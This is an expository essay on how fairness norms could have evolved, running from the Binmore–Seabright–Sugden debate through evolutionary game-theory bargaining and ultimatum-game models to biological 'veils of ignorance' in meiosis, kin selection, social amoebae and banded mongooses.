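The economist Paul Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, asks why a sense of justice would have evolved. If foragers watched one another closely enough to punish every cheat, they could have settled on an equilibrium by open bargaining, and anyone with a gene for consulting the veil would probably have lost out to neighbours who pressed their own interests. If they watched less closely, cheats would have broken up many of the arrangements that fairness was supposed to select. Seabright adds that Binmore offers no model of how such a gene could have spread.

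Seabright thinks people probably need more contact to enforce a deal than to negotiate one, though the reverse would resolve the difficulty. A band can agree on its rules at an occasional meeting, but enforcing them requires someone to see each offence, and someone else to see whether that witness does anything about it.

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, replies that fairness is older than language, so the first people to use it had no way to negotiate. This is a good answer to the claim that bargaining would have made fairness unnecessary. He could also say that a fair-minded forager loses little to a selfish one if the indices already reflect bargaining power. He adds that watching others takes almost no effort in a small community, and that the neighbours in his own village enjoyed keeping track of him. This answer is weaker because, as Seabright points out, hunters often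 split up, and someone who finds honey can eat some and hide the rest. Binmore himself says in the lecture that foragers hoard food when they think they can get away with it. Perhaps the early pacts covered mainly large kills, which are hard to hide.

Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, criticizes the same foundation on different grounds, arguing that the folk theorem's equilibria are not dynamically stable in games with several players. This objection weakens Binmore's picture of a band enforcing its norms together more than his claim that cooperation began between pairs. Ross (2006), in *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design*, defends Binmore and says that both critics overlook how much his modelling of evolution depends on scale.

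Seabright's own theory is that people evolved a real liking for returning kindness and punishing cheats, even when they don't benefit from it. A few people like this give others a reason to behave well too, to protect their reputations. Seabright thinks laughter, which is hard to fake, may help show who can be trusted. Binmore replies that any newspaper is full of examples of successful deceit.

### Drivers at a crossroads

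Sugden, in his discussion of the lecture, agrees with Binmore that morality evolved and has no higher authority, but doubts that the veil has anything to do with it. He imagines two drivers approaching a crossroads from opposite directions, one wanting to go straight on and the other wanting to turn across the first driver's path. On Binmore's theory, each should work out what the two of them would have agreed to in the original position, taking account of how their interests compare. In Sugden's experience, whoever arrives first goes first. He follows this rule because he expects other drivers to, and he thinks breaking it is unfair because it harms people who relied on it. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and to apply in new places.

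Binmore replies that he too believes norms evolve gradually, and that the two of them disagree about whether fairness norms are special. He defends his use of rational bargaining theory by arguing that a Nash equilibrium can be interpreted either as an outcome that rational players have no reason to leave or as a point where evolution stops.

That is true, but it does not answer Sugden's point. A driving rule that favours the first to arrive is an equilibrium, and so is one that favours the larger car. Evolution can settle on either, and the double interpretation gives no reason to expect the rule that imaginary bargainers would have agreed on. Evidence about whether norms respond to need could help to decide between the two views, because a convention like the one at the crossroads does not depend on how much each driver needs to hurry, while Binmore's norms should give more to people in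 greater need.

### Whether the step is explained

Binmore's sequence of small changes is possible, though he presents several of them as guesses, and it explains why nothing wholly new had to evolve. It is less clear what anyone gained by merging insurance with family feeling, since each can work without the other. Family feeling alone achieves little. If the foragers met only once, a lucky one who cared about the partner as much as about a full cousin would give 0.15 units, and one who cared half as much about the partner as about themselves, as for a sibling, would give 2. Self-interested insurance can sustain an even split without anyone having to imagine being someone else.

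The argument from mistakes does not help much either. Patient people can sustain so many divisions that almost any habit, including a family one, has a good chance of surviving among strangers. We can therefore infer little from a habit's survival about which habit it was.

Seabright suggests how people might have gained from imagining another person's position. If you fed me when I was hungry, I do best to repay you when you are hungry, because the food is then worth most to you. Partners who can tell when the other is in need therefore get more out of the same food. Insurance could plausibly have led to empathy for this reason. This does not explain the veil, though, because I can understand how hungry you are without pretending that I might have been you.

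Binmore says in a note to his reply that people need not imagine bargaining behind the veil, because evolution will produce the same outcome as if they had. This assumes less about our ancestors' minds, but it also weakens the argument from shared wiring, which was about what minds do. Other theories reach similar outcomes without a veil. According to Le Pargneux, André and colleagues hold that people need others to choose them as partners, and that the moral sense therefore computes a version of the Nash bargain. In a related model, from *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, each partner's opportunities elsewhere determine the proportions of a fair split, so culture does not have to set them. For now, Binmore has asserted that people came to choose as though they might have been someone else, but has not explained how.

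His theory also relies less on that pretence than Rawls's does. Suppose Ann finds all 10 units every day of her life and Bob finds none. Behind Rawls's veil, the parties would want her to share. Binmore's egalitarian rule measures Ann's gain from the 10 units she already has. No division can give her more than that, so fairness does not require her to give Bob anything.

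## Evolutionary models of fair division

Binmore and Sugden agree that fairness norms evolved gradually, but disagree about whether evolution should lead to what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Evolutionary game theory studies this question using models in which players never imagine being anybody else. In the simplest models, each player follows a fixed strategy without thinking, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common, either because successful players have more offspring or because others copy them.

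The usual rule for this growth is the replicator dynamics, which biologists introduced in 1978. In the version that proceeds by generations,

new share of a strategy = old share × (its average payoff ÷ the population's average payoff)

A strategy that earns 10% more than average grows by 10%. Several models of learning by imitation lead to the same rule, so the rule can describe customs as well as genes.

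### Three demands for a cake

The philosopher Brian Skyrms applied this rule to the division of a cake in a 1996 book. Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, later supplied the proofs. Two strangers each demand a share without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to more than the whole cake, both get nothing. Modest players demand one third, fair players one half and greedy players two thirds. If m of the population is modest and g is greedy, the average payoffs are

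- 1/3 for modest players, whose demand is compatible with any other
- 1/2 × (1 − g) for fair players, who get nothing when they meet a greedy one
- 2/3 × m for greedy players, who are paid only when they meet a modest one.

If each type starts with a third of the population, modest and fair players both earn 0.333 and greedy ones earn 0.222. In the next generation only 25% are greedy, so fair players earn 0.375, more than modest ones. The share of fair players rises to 43% one generation later and eventually reaches 100%.

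But if the population starts with 50% modest, 40% greedy and 10% fair players, the fair players average 0.3 of a cake and the others 0.333. The fair players die out, and the population settles at half modest and half greedy. Both types then average a third of a cake, and a fair newcomer would average only a quarter. A third of the cake is wasted, because two greedy players get nothing when they meet and two modest players leave some unclaimed. Anyone choosing between the two populations before learning their own type would pick the fair one, where everyone gets half a cake, but nobody in the unequal population can bring that about by changing only their own demand.

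To find out how often populations fall into such traps, Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, ran a finer version of the game, with ten dimes to divide, from 100,000 random starting points. Equal division took over in 62% of runs. Another 27% ended in a mixture of people demanding four dimes and people demanding six, and 9% in a mixture of three and seven. When they varied the size of the coins, between 57% and 63% of starting points led to equal division. Selection therefore favours equal shares without anyone reasoning about fairness, but equal division failed to take over in nearly four runs out of ten, so the custom needs some further explanation. Skyrms thinks a result of this kind shows only how equal division could have evolved.

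### Meeting one's own kind

Skyrms looked at what happens if people meet their own type more often than by chance, because fair players do best with each other and greedy players do worst with each other. In his formula, a player whose type makes up share x of the population meets another of that type with probability x + e(1 − x), where e measures the extra tendency to meet one's own type. When e is 0.2, every population that includes some fair players ends up with only fair players.

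With e at 0.2, modest and greedy players in the trap would balance at 62.5% and 37.5%, each earning 0.333 on average. A rare fair player would earn 0.35, because one in five of its meetings is with another fair player. Fair players can invade whenever e is above one sixth.

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, ask why greedy players would accept being paired with their own type. Fair players gain by seeking each other out, but greedy players gain by avoiding each other, and modest players have no reason to care whom they meet. If only fair players seek out their own type, with the same e of 0.2, a rare fair player earns 0.3 in the trap, which is stable again. When D'Arms and colleagues also let greedy players avoid each other, the set of starting points that lead to the trap grew by about 67%, and by roughly another 13% when being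 choosy reduced a player's payoff.

This objection is good if people pick their partners deliberately, but weaker if they live near those they learned from. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each divided ten dimes with each of eight neighbours and then copied the most successful of them. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. The exceptions all began with fewer than seventeen fair players.

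Fairness spreads at the edge of a fair patch. A player there who demands six dimes gets nothing from three fair neighbours, because their demands are incompatible, and can collect at most 30 dimes from the other five. The fair neighbours collect 35, and fair players one row further back collect 40, so players along the edge copy the fair ones. When Alexander and Skyrms gave every player a new random set of neighbours each generation, equal division took over in only about 70% of runs, so proximity was responsible for most of the improvement.

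### Waiting for mistakes

Peyton Young's 1993 bargaining model reaches a definite outcome in another way. In each round, a member of one group, such as landowners, bargains with a member of another, such as tenants. Each looks at a random sample of the other group's recent demands and makes the demand that would do best against that sample. Occasionally someone makes an arbitrary demand, by mistake or as an experiment.

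Once a convention has formed, all recent demands are alike and everyone conforms, so only a cluster of mistakes can change it. Suppose there are 10 units to divide in steps of 0.1, and the convention is 5 each. If some landowners mistakenly demand 5.1, a tenant who demands 5 may get nothing, while one who demands 4.9 can still make a deal. A tenant whose utility equals the amount received switches to 4.9 once more than 2% of the sampled demands are 5.1. A tenant with the foragers' square-root utility switches at about 1%, because a failed deal is worse for that tenant relative to losing 0.1 units.

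If the tenants are risk-averse and the landowners are not, it takes fewer mistakes to push down the tenants' share than the landowners'. The convention tends to drift until both sides are equally hard to move, with the tenants getting about 3.3 units and the landowners about 6.7. Each side then gives way when the proportion of mistakes exceeds 1.5%. In general, a side with share x gives way when this proportion exceeds roughly the step multiplied by u′(x)/u(x), where u′ is the utility of a further unit. The product of the two sides' utilities is largest where this threshold is the same for both, so the most durable convention is the Nash bargaining solution, provided both groups consult equally large samples. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at this convention.

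Young's players thus reach the bargain towards which Binmore expects social indices to drift, even though the players have no such indices. That bargain gives less to a hungrier group, because a failed deal would hurt it more, whereas someone choosing behind the veil would usually want that group to have more.

Alexander and Skyrms complain that this explanation "lives at infinity". In their own game, a population of 10,000 in the mixture of four and six dimes has about 3,333 people who demand six. Demanding five pays better only when fewer than 2,000 people demand six, so 1,334 of them would have to experiment with five at the same time. *Evolutionary Dynamics of the Nash Demand Game* offers an explanation that requires less. It models experimentation as a steady diffusion of strategies, and finds that a fair split results where any division could have been stable without diffusion.

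### Why low offers win the ultimatum game

In most evolutionary models of the ultimatum game, players propose and respond equally often. A strategy consists of an offer and a threshold, the lowest offer the player will accept. Suppose everyone offers 5 units out of 10 and refuses anything less. A player who would accept any offer earns as much as the others, so such players can become common by chance. Once they exceed 56% of the population, a proposer who offers 1 unit earns more than one who offers 5. Players who refuse low offers then earn less than those who accept them, and both thresholds and offers fall towards zero.

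An equal chance of holding each position does not prevent this. If fitness equals the amount of food a player receives, customs of splitting 9 to 1 and splitting evenly both average 5 units per player. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, note that, for the same reason, competition between groups would not favour the fairer custom.

Mistakes can keep offers up because the two sides lose different amounts from them. A responder who refuses 1 unit out of 10 loses 1, but the proposer loses 9. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning to Be Imperfect*, showed that the replicator dynamics can therefore settle on outcomes in which responders still turn down low offers. In Rand and colleagues' model, 100 players often misjudge who is doing well, so less successful strategies sometimes spread. For a range of error rates, average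 offers lie between 30% and 50% of the sum and average thresholds between 25% and 40%, close to what people do in experiments.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that this match is largely an artefact. In the original simulations, new strategies are random numbers between 0 and 1. Their average, one half, is higher than the offers and thresholds that selection favours, so new strategies keep pulling the averages up. Offers and thresholds are considerably lower if new strategies differ from old ones by at most 0.1. Rand and colleagues had also tried small changes and considered the results qualitatively similar. But even with small changes, the averages approach one half as selection weakens, so a modeller can get any average between zero and one half by choosing the strength of selection.

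Akdeniz and van Veelen's other argument seems decisive. If refusing an offer only does harm, zero should be the most common threshold, and higher thresholds should be progressively rarer. In the experiments they pooled, more people had thresholds between 25% and 50% than below 25%. A model therefore needs some way for refusing to be beneficial.

In a 2000 model by Nowak, Page and Sigmund, proposers sometimes learn what a responder has accepted before, and offer less to someone known to accept less. Accepting a low offer can therefore lead to low offers later. Suppose proposers offer 1 unit to strangers but match the threshold of anyone whose threshold they know. A responder who holds out for 4 units gets them whenever the proposer knows this, and nothing otherwise, while one who accepts anything gets at most 1. Holding out earns more on average if proposers know the threshold more than a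 quarter of the time.

Akdeniz and van Veelen interpret this as commitment. Refusing an offer leaves a responder worse off, but being known as someone who will refuse is an advantage, and others may recognise this trait without seeing any past behaviour. The mechanism does not specifically favour an even split. When proposers in their version always know the responder's threshold, responders get most of the sum.

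A few well-informed players may be enough to start a population evolving toward fairness. Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, add artificial agents to a population of simulated people who copy each other. The agents offer each person the smallest amount they infer that person will accept, and are more likely to accept generous offers. When about a tenth of interactions involved artificial agents, some populations became fair and some stayed selfish. In other populations, people made fair offers to the agents but rejected one another's offers, an outcome that no one choosing behind a veil of ignorance would have wanted.

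Results can also change when the same people play more than one kind of game. Zollman (2008), in *Explaining fairness in complex environments*, found that fair behaviour was more likely to evolve in a hybrid of the ultimatum and demand games than in either alone.

### Leaving for another partner

A responder who can change partners does not need a reputation to get a fair offer. Suppose that a responder who leaves loses 0.5 units finding a new partner, and is then equally likely to be the proposer or the responder. Whatever the usual split of the 10 units, the two roles average 5, so leaving is worth 4.5. A responder should therefore refuse anything less than 4.5, and a proposer who knows this should offer that much. As the loss from changing partners shrinks, the offer approaches an even split. Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard published a model based on this reasoning in 2011.

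The equal chance of each role matters here, though it doesn't in the basic ultimatum game. If responders always remain responders, those who leave get only the usual offer from another proposer, minus what they lose by searching. Each proposer can then offer slightly less than usual without losing any responders, so offers fall towards zero.

Not everyone has equally good alternatives. Suppose two skilled people produce 12 units together, two unskilled people produce 6, and a mixed pair produces 9. If people can change partners almost freely, a skilled person can get 6 units by working with another skilled person, and will not accept less in a mixed pair. That leaves 3 for the unskilled partner, who could get no more elsewhere. Each person's share is then proportional to their contribution. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* points out that fairness means equality in explanations based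 on noise, spite or neighbourhoods, and that researchers have rarely checked whether these explanations can produce proportional shares.

Partner choice therefore explains well why many people believe that those who contribute more should get more. But this norm, like the 9-to-1 split between a skilled and an unskilled forager, does not insure anyone against being unskilled.

*Free to choose* contrasts partner choice with partner control, in which people stay with a bad partner and try to change the partner's behaviour, as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. There is some evidence that people choose partners for their fairness. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) found that people choosing between a rich, stingy partner and a poor, fair one tended to pick the fair one. The preference was stronger when wealth was liable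 to change, which makes sense because current wealth is then a poor guide to what a partner will have to share.

### Selection on preferences

Real people can adjust their demands to the person they are dealing with. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced models that allow for this. Players choose according to their preferences, and selection favors the preferences that bring in more food or money. Fair-minded players did well in their model, but only because players could see one another's preferences.

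Torsell's recent model in *Egalitarianism and Evolution* avoids that assumption by letting people learn. It pairs players for fifty rounds, and in each round both demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units out of 10. Each player tallies the other's past demands and chooses the best reply to that tally. Selfish players care only about their own share. Fair-minded players subtract a quarter of the difference between the two shares from the value of their own. The table shows how much a player collects on average over the fifty rounds.

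| | Selfish partner | Fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish player** | 228 | 223 |
| **Fair-minded player** | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded players earn more than selfish ones with either kind of partner, so they take over under any process that favours higher earnings. Two fair-minded players agree on a split after about three rounds, compared with six for two selfish players, so they waste less. Fair-minded players are also slower to accept a small share. When a mixed pair settles on an unequal split, the fair-minded player gets the larger share more than three times as often as the selfish one.

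The result shows that a dislike of inequality can benefit those who have it, even when nobody can see it. The result depends on long partnerships, and Torsell includes only two types of preference. Someone who always demanded 7.5 might do well against these learners. The advantage of disliking inequality nearly disappears when the unequal demands are 4 and 6, because there is less to gain or lose by holding out.

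Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull's 2013 article on "Homo moralis" does not restrict the possible preferences in this way. They ask which preferences can survive when players cannot see each other's types, but meet their own type more often than chance would imply. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff to someone who plays x against a partner who plays y. The preferences that survive are

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

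The first term is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the person would get if their partner acted the same way, which resembles Immanuel Kant's test of whether a person could want everyone to follow their rule. κ is 0 for a selfish person and 1 for a fully Kantian one.

Alger and Weibull prove that selection favours the κ equal to the extra probability of meeting one's own type. If that probability is 0.2, a rare type that plays x among people who play y earns π(x, x) a fifth of the time and π(x, y) the rest of the time. A person with κ = 0.2 maximizes this average, so no other type can do better.

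The formula assumes that both players face the same choices, which is not true of a lucky and an unlucky forager. Alger and Weibull deal with such games by giving each player an equal chance of each role, and treating a plan for both roles as a single strategy. This is the foragers' choice of a policy before the coin falls. If a forager plans to give t units when lucky, the preference comes down to maximizing

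√(10 − t) + κ√t

The best gift is 10κ²/(1 + κ²) units. When κ is 1, the forager gives 5 units, the amount someone behind the veil would choose. The gift falls to 2 units when κ is 1/2 and to about 0.15 units when κ is 1/8.

Siblings and full cousins would make the same gifts out of family feeling, so partial Kantians are indistinguishable from altruists in this game. They differ in Skyrms's game. When half the population is modest and half greedy, a partial Kantian with a κ above one third demands half the cake, because everyone could do that without wasting any cake. An altruist demands one third, which leaves more for others.

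Neither kind of person has a reason to refuse a low offer in the ultimatum game, since refusing helps nobody. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* makes a related point about Hamilton's rule, which weighs benefits to relatives by how closely related they are. Because the rule gives each relative one fixed weight, it cannot explain why someone would be generous to a person when ahead and spiteful to the same person when behind.

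### When everyone can see who is who

In Skyrms's unequal population, people waste cake because they have no way to tell who should yield. Suppose that half the players wear blue and half wear green, that the colours are unrelated to strength, skill or need, and that when the two colours meet, blue demands two thirds and green one third. Every such meeting uses up the whole cake. A green player who demands half gets nothing, and a blue player who demands half gives up a sixth of the cake. Neither player can gain by changing their demand alone, and fair players can no longer take over by wasting less.

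Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young built a model of this kind around 2000. Each player has one of two colours and demands 30, 50 or 70 units out of 100. Players remember what earlier partners of each colour demanded and usually choose the best reply. In some runs, players of the same colour came to share equally, while one colour regularly took 70 units when bargaining with the other. Mistakes could eventually undo this custom, but it could last for a very long time.

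Cailin O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) applies the idea to groups such as genders and ethnic minorities. Building on work by Justin Bruner, it shows that a minority can end up with less merely because it is small. If a tenth of the population is green, the rest is blue, and people meet at random, nine in ten of a green player's partners are blue, but only one in ten of a blue player's partners is green. Green players therefore learn how to deal with blue players faster than blue players learn how to deal with them.

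If players start out demanding 4, 5 or 6 of 10 units with equal frequency, demanding 4 earns 4 units on average, demanding 5 earns 3.33 and demanding 6 earns 2. Green players, who learn faster, therefore learn to ask for 4, and blue players then learn to ask for 6. The effect depends on the available demands. If they are 3, 5 and 7, demanding 5 earns the most at first, so the faster learners start by asking for an equal share.

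Fixed positions can also arise from people's place in a network. *Evolution of collective fairness in complex networks through degree-based role assignment* (Teixeira, Santos and colleagues, 2021) simulates an ultimatum game in which one player makes an offer to a group. When the best-connected players nearly always made the offers, they earned about five times as much per game as the least connected. Requiring 90% rather than 10% of a group to accept an offer reduced the ratio to about three.

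In these simulations, offers were highest when the least connected players proposed, and average earnings rose too. Choosing proposers at random was not enough to produce generous offers. When the least connected players propose, well-connected players mostly receive offers and do better if their neighbours are generous, so others copy strategies from places where offers are high.

### What equal shares depend on

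| Model | What pushes shares towards equality | If each person keeps one visible position |
|---|---|---|
| Skyrms, random meetings | Role uncertainty, because nothing marks who should yield | Unequal customs are stable and waste nothing |
| Alexander and Skyrms, neighbours | Relatedness in a broad sense, because like meets like | Less help between groups that follow different strategies |
| Alger and Weibull | Relatedness, combined with an equal chance of each role | A person who is always lucky gains nothing from a general rule of giving |
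| Nowak, Page and Sigmund | Repetition, through reputation | Offers can still rise, but need not stop at half |
| Torsell | Repetition with the same partner | Outside the model |
| André and Baumard | Partner choice, combined with an equal chance of each role | Offers fall towards zero if responders never propose |
| Rand and colleagues | Random error | Error can still keep offers above zero |
| Young | Rare mistakes, if both sides are equally risk-averse | Positions are already fixed, and the more cautious side gets less |

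André and Baumard's model and Alger and Weibull's come closest to a prior choice, because in both a person could also end up in the other role. But the equal chance of each role is an assumption of the models, not a product of evolution. How well they explain real norms therefore depends on how often people who give today need help later.

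## Veils of ignorance among animals and genes

For genes, an equal chance of each position is a physical fact. Animals and plants make eggs and sperm by a process that gives nearly every gene the same chance of reaching the next generation. Biologists call this a veil of ignorance, meaning that a gene cannot act one way when it is about to be passed on and another way when it is not.

### A fair coin for every gene

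Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm (gametes), puts only one copy in each gamete. Suppose an animal has version A of a gene on one chromosome of a pair and version a on the other. If meiosis is fair, as it usually is, each version has a one-half chance of entering any given gamete, so an animal that leaves 10 successful gametes passes on 5 copies of each version on average. Version A can leave more copies only by increasing the number of successful gametes, for example by making the animal healthier, and that benefits version a just as much.

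Okasha (2012), in *Social justice, genomic justice, and the veil of ignorance*, matches this step by step with Harsanyi's theorem. The society is the set of genes in one body, an arrangement is a batch of gametes the body might leave, and a gene's utility is its number of copies in the batch. Suppose an animal with alleles A and a leaves two gametes, both carrying A. A's utility is 2 and a's is 0, so an observer with an even chance of being either would value the batch at 1. Under fair meiosis, a batch of two is equally likely to be AA, Aa, aA or aa, so A averages (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1 copy, as does a. Okasha proves that the observer's average and the average under fair meiosis always rank batches alike, by the animal's total number of gametes.

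Copies of a gene can be counted and compared, so Okasha's version escapes Sen and Weymark's objection that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure welfare. Averaging over chances also makes sense here, because in a large population where each animal's luck is independent, a gene that leaves 1 or 3 copies with equal probability spreads as fast as one that always leaves 2. This would not hold for bad weather, which strikes many animals at once, but it holds for meiosis, because the outcome in one animal does not affect the outcome in another.

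So genes are like foragers whose utility equals the amount of food they get, and such foragers gain nothing from an even split. The meiotic veil does not favour equality and has no counterpart to the maximin rule. A single coin toss that put A into all the gametes or none of them would align the genes' interests just as well, and Okasha admits he does not know why a separate toss for each gamete evolved instead.

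### Genes that cheat

Some genes, known as segregation distorters, get into more than half of the gametes. In fruit flies, one such gene makes a toxin that disables any gamete without an antidote, and a nearby gene on the same chromosome supplies the antidote. The two genes are nearly always inherited together, so the gametes that die are mostly those carrying other versions of them.

In Okasha's example, an animal with two ordinary versions of a gene (aa) leaves 10 successful gametes. An animal with one distorter (Aa) leaves 9, of which 6 carry A and 3 carry a. An animal with two distorters (AA) leaves 8. The table shows how many copies each version passes on, depending on which version it shares a body with.

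| | Shares a body with a | Shares a body with A |
|---|---|---|
| **a, when A distorts** | 5 | 3 |
| **A, when A distorts** | 6 | 4 |
| **a, under fair meiosis** | 5 | 4.5 |
| **A, under fair meiosis** | 4.5 | 4 |

The top two rows are a Prisoner's Dilemma. The distorter always leaves one more copy than the ordinary version would, so it should spread until every animal carries two distorters and leaves 8 gametes instead of 10. (Okasha writes that the population settles at about 45% A, but his figures do not imply this. A stable mixture would need two distorters to do more damage together, for instance by cutting the total to 5.) Under fair meiosis, the ordinary version does better whichever version it is paired with, so the dilemma disappears. Ignorance did not remove the dilemma for the foragers, because each forager, unlike a gene, could still plan to keep the food if lucky.

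Distortion harms most of the other genes in the body. A gene on a different chromosome gets no larger share of the gametes, but more of its copies end up in offspring that carry the distorter and reproduce less. In 1985 the biologist Ilan Eshel showed that selection therefore favours genes on other chromosomes that restore fair meiosis. Egbert Leigh had earlier compared the genome to a "parliament of genes" that stops small groups from profiting at the expense of the rest. David Haig and Alan Grafen proposed that genes might restore fairness by increasing the rate at which paired chromosomes swap segments. This separates the toxin gene from its antidote, so the toxin is as likely to destroy copies of its own gene as copies of a rival.

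Genes close to a distorter benefit from it instead, since they tend to be inherited with it and share its advantage. But a genome has many more distant genes than close ones. This is probably why selection keeps suppressing distorters and meiosis is usually fair.

### Hamilton's rule and two kinds of ignorance

Genes in different bodies do not share a meiosis, but relatives carry copies of the same genes. In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. Let c be the cost to the helper in offspring, b the benefit to the recipient, and r their relatedness, which measures how much likelier than a random member of the population the recipient is to carry a given gene of the helper's. Hamilton's rule is that helping spreads if

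r × b > c

Suppose an animal that helps a relative has 1 fewer offspring, and the relative has 4 more. Weighted by relatedness (r), those 4 offspring count as 2 if the relative is a full sibling (r = 1/2) but only 0.5 if it is a full cousin (r = 1/8). Helping spreads when this weighted benefit is greater than 1, so an animal that can tell siblings from cousins should help only siblings. An animal that cannot tell them apart, and meets both equally often, should help both, because the average relatedness is 0.3125 and the average weighted benefit is 1.25.

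Queller and Strassmann (2013), in *The veil of ignorance can favour biological cooperation*, distinguish this ignorance of relatedness from ignorance of payoff, where an animal cannot tell whether it will gain or lose by cooperating. One of their examples, described in *Ignorance is sometimes bliss* (Washington University in St. Louis), is the milkweed tussock caterpillar. It is poisonous and its bright colours warn predators off, but an inexperienced predator may have to kill one caterpillar to learn what the colours mean. A caterpillar that could foresee being the one killed would do better with dull colours. Because no caterpillar can foresee this, selection favours bright colours for all of them.

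Honeybees illustrate ignorance of relatedness. A queen mates with many males, so a hive contains 17 or 20 groups of workers with different fathers. Workers recognize outsiders by smell, but nestmates' scents rub off on one another until the whole hive smells alike, and workers treat full and half sisters the same. If workers could tell full sisters from half sisters, Queller suggests, they would stay near the royal cells to make sure a full sister became the next queen, instead of foraging. He leaves open whether the shared scent evolved because it hides kinship, or evolved for another reason and lasted because it prevents conflict.

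Ignorance does not always increase cooperation, though. If the help in the earlier example gave the recipient only 3 offspring, an animal that could recognize its siblings would still help them, but one that could not would help nobody, because 0.3125 × 3 is less than 1. Faria and Gardner (2020), in *Does kin discrimination promote cooperation?*, prove that the effect of ignorance depends on how the best level of cooperation rises with relatedness. In one of their models, half of all groups have a relatedness of 0.2 and half 0.8. When cooperating more than one's neighbours only slightly reduces one's share of the group's success, ignorance raises average cooperation from 61% to 67%. When it greatly reduces that share, ignorance lowers the average from 39% to 33%. They see no reason to expect the first case to be the usual one.

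### Amoebae that build a stalk

Queller and Strassmann's main example of ignorance of payoff is the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which lives in soil as single cells that eat bacteria. When food runs out, up to hundreds of thousands of cells gather into a slug, which crawls to a suitable place and turns into a stalk with a ball of spores on top. Medina, Shreenidhi and colleagues report in *Cooperation and conflict in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum* that about 20% of the cells die to form the stalk, which helps passing animals carry the spores away.

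If nothing about an amoeba predicted its fate, it would have about an 80% chance of becoming a spore. Joining the slug would then be the better option if a spore's prospects were more than 1.25 times those of an amoeba that stayed out. But an amoeba's fate is partly predictable. In *Lineage priming and cell type proportioning*, Salvidge, Brimson and colleagues (2026) find that cells that have recently divided when starvation begins are more likely to end up in the stalk, perhaps because they have less energy. Random differences in gene activity also affect a cell's fate, so cells at the same stage of the cell cycle can end up in different roles. Some recently divided cells might do better if selection could make them stay out of the slug.

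In the wild this may not matter much, because most cells in a slug are clones. Medina and colleagues cite estimates of 0.86 to 0.975 for the average relatedness within a stalk and its spores. A cell that dies in the stalk therefore helps near-perfect copies of its own genes, and Hamilton's rule can explain the sacrifice without a veil.

In *Developmental constraints enforce altruism and avert the tragedy of the commons* (2022), Belcher, Madgwick and colleagues mixed unrelated strains in the laboratory to see what happens when relatedness is low. They estimated from groups of three strains that the benefit of investing in the stalk was 12 times the cost. By Hamilton's rule, a strain should contribute nothing once its relatedness to the group falls below 1/12. In the simplest version of their model, three equally common strains should build 82% of the ideal stalk, ten strains 18%, and twelve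 or more none.

Investment did fall as the researchers added strains, and more of the stalks collapsed, so the amoebae respond to some sign of how many of their neighbours are kin. But even the most mixed groups went on building stalks. The researchers trace this to a chemical feedback that corrects errors in development. Future spore cells release a substance that turns cells into stalk, and future stalk cells break it down. If too few cells are becoming stalk, the substance builds up and converts some of the others, so a strain that detects it is among strangers still can't take full advantage of them. Consistent with this, a strain that made up 5% of a group contributed less when a single other strain made up the rest than when it was one of twenty equal strains, because the large partner was already building enough stalk to keep the substance in check.

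### Mongooses that cannot tell whose pups are whose

Banded mongooses live in groups of about 10 to 30. All the pregnant females in a group, five on average, usually give birth on the same morning in one underground den. They suckle one another's pups without apparent preference. When the pups come out a month later, each pairs up with an adult escort, who feeds and protects it until it is about three months old. Escorts do not favour their own kin. When females give birth at different times, however, they kill pups that cannot be theirs, which suggests that they spare pups born on the same morning because they can't identify their own.

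Marshall, Johnstone and colleagues (2021), in *A veil of ignorance can promote fairness in a mammal society*, model two mothers with one pup each. If the mothers know which pup is whose, each raises her own. If they don't know, each pup is equally likely to be either mother's. In one case, the pups start at sizes 0.3 and 0.1, and caring for a pup is three times as taxing for the weaker mother as for the stronger one. If each mother gives the amount of care that serves her best, both pups reach 0.4 when the stronger mother raises the small pup, but 0.53 and 0.23 when she raises the large one. Both mothers can expect more descendants under the first arrangement, so they agree that the stronger should raise the smaller pup. When the mothers are more alike, they disagree because each would rather raise the larger pup.

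To create large differences, the researchers fed half the pregnant females in each of seven wild groups in Uganda an average of 50 grams of cooked egg a day, about a third of their energy needs. Over three years, the experiment included 34 litters, from 101 fed and 97 unfed pregnancies. Of the 100 pups that emerged from the dens, 50 belonged to fed mothers and 50 to unfed mothers. *Ignorance breeds fairness*, the team's account of the project, adds that the observers did not know which pup belonged to which mother until the DNA results came back.

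Fed mothers gained 24% in weight during pregnancy, compared with 15% for unfed mothers, and they spent more time escorting pups afterwards. They gave the extra care to the pups of unfed mothers rather than to their own. Males and unfed mothers showed no clear preference. The smaller pups therefore received more care, and their escorts fed them more often.

| | Pups of fed mothers | Pups of unfed mothers |
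|---|---|---|
| Estimated weight at birth | 165 g | 142 g |
| Weight at 30 days | 316 g | 299 g |
| Weight at 60–90 days | 414 g | 421 g |

The study found no detectable difference between the two kinds of pup in survival to three months, six months or one year, but it included so few pups that it could have missed a moderate difference. Its estimate of how strongly fed mothers preferred the smaller pups also has a wide margin of error. The evidence that the smaller pups caught up in weight is stronger.

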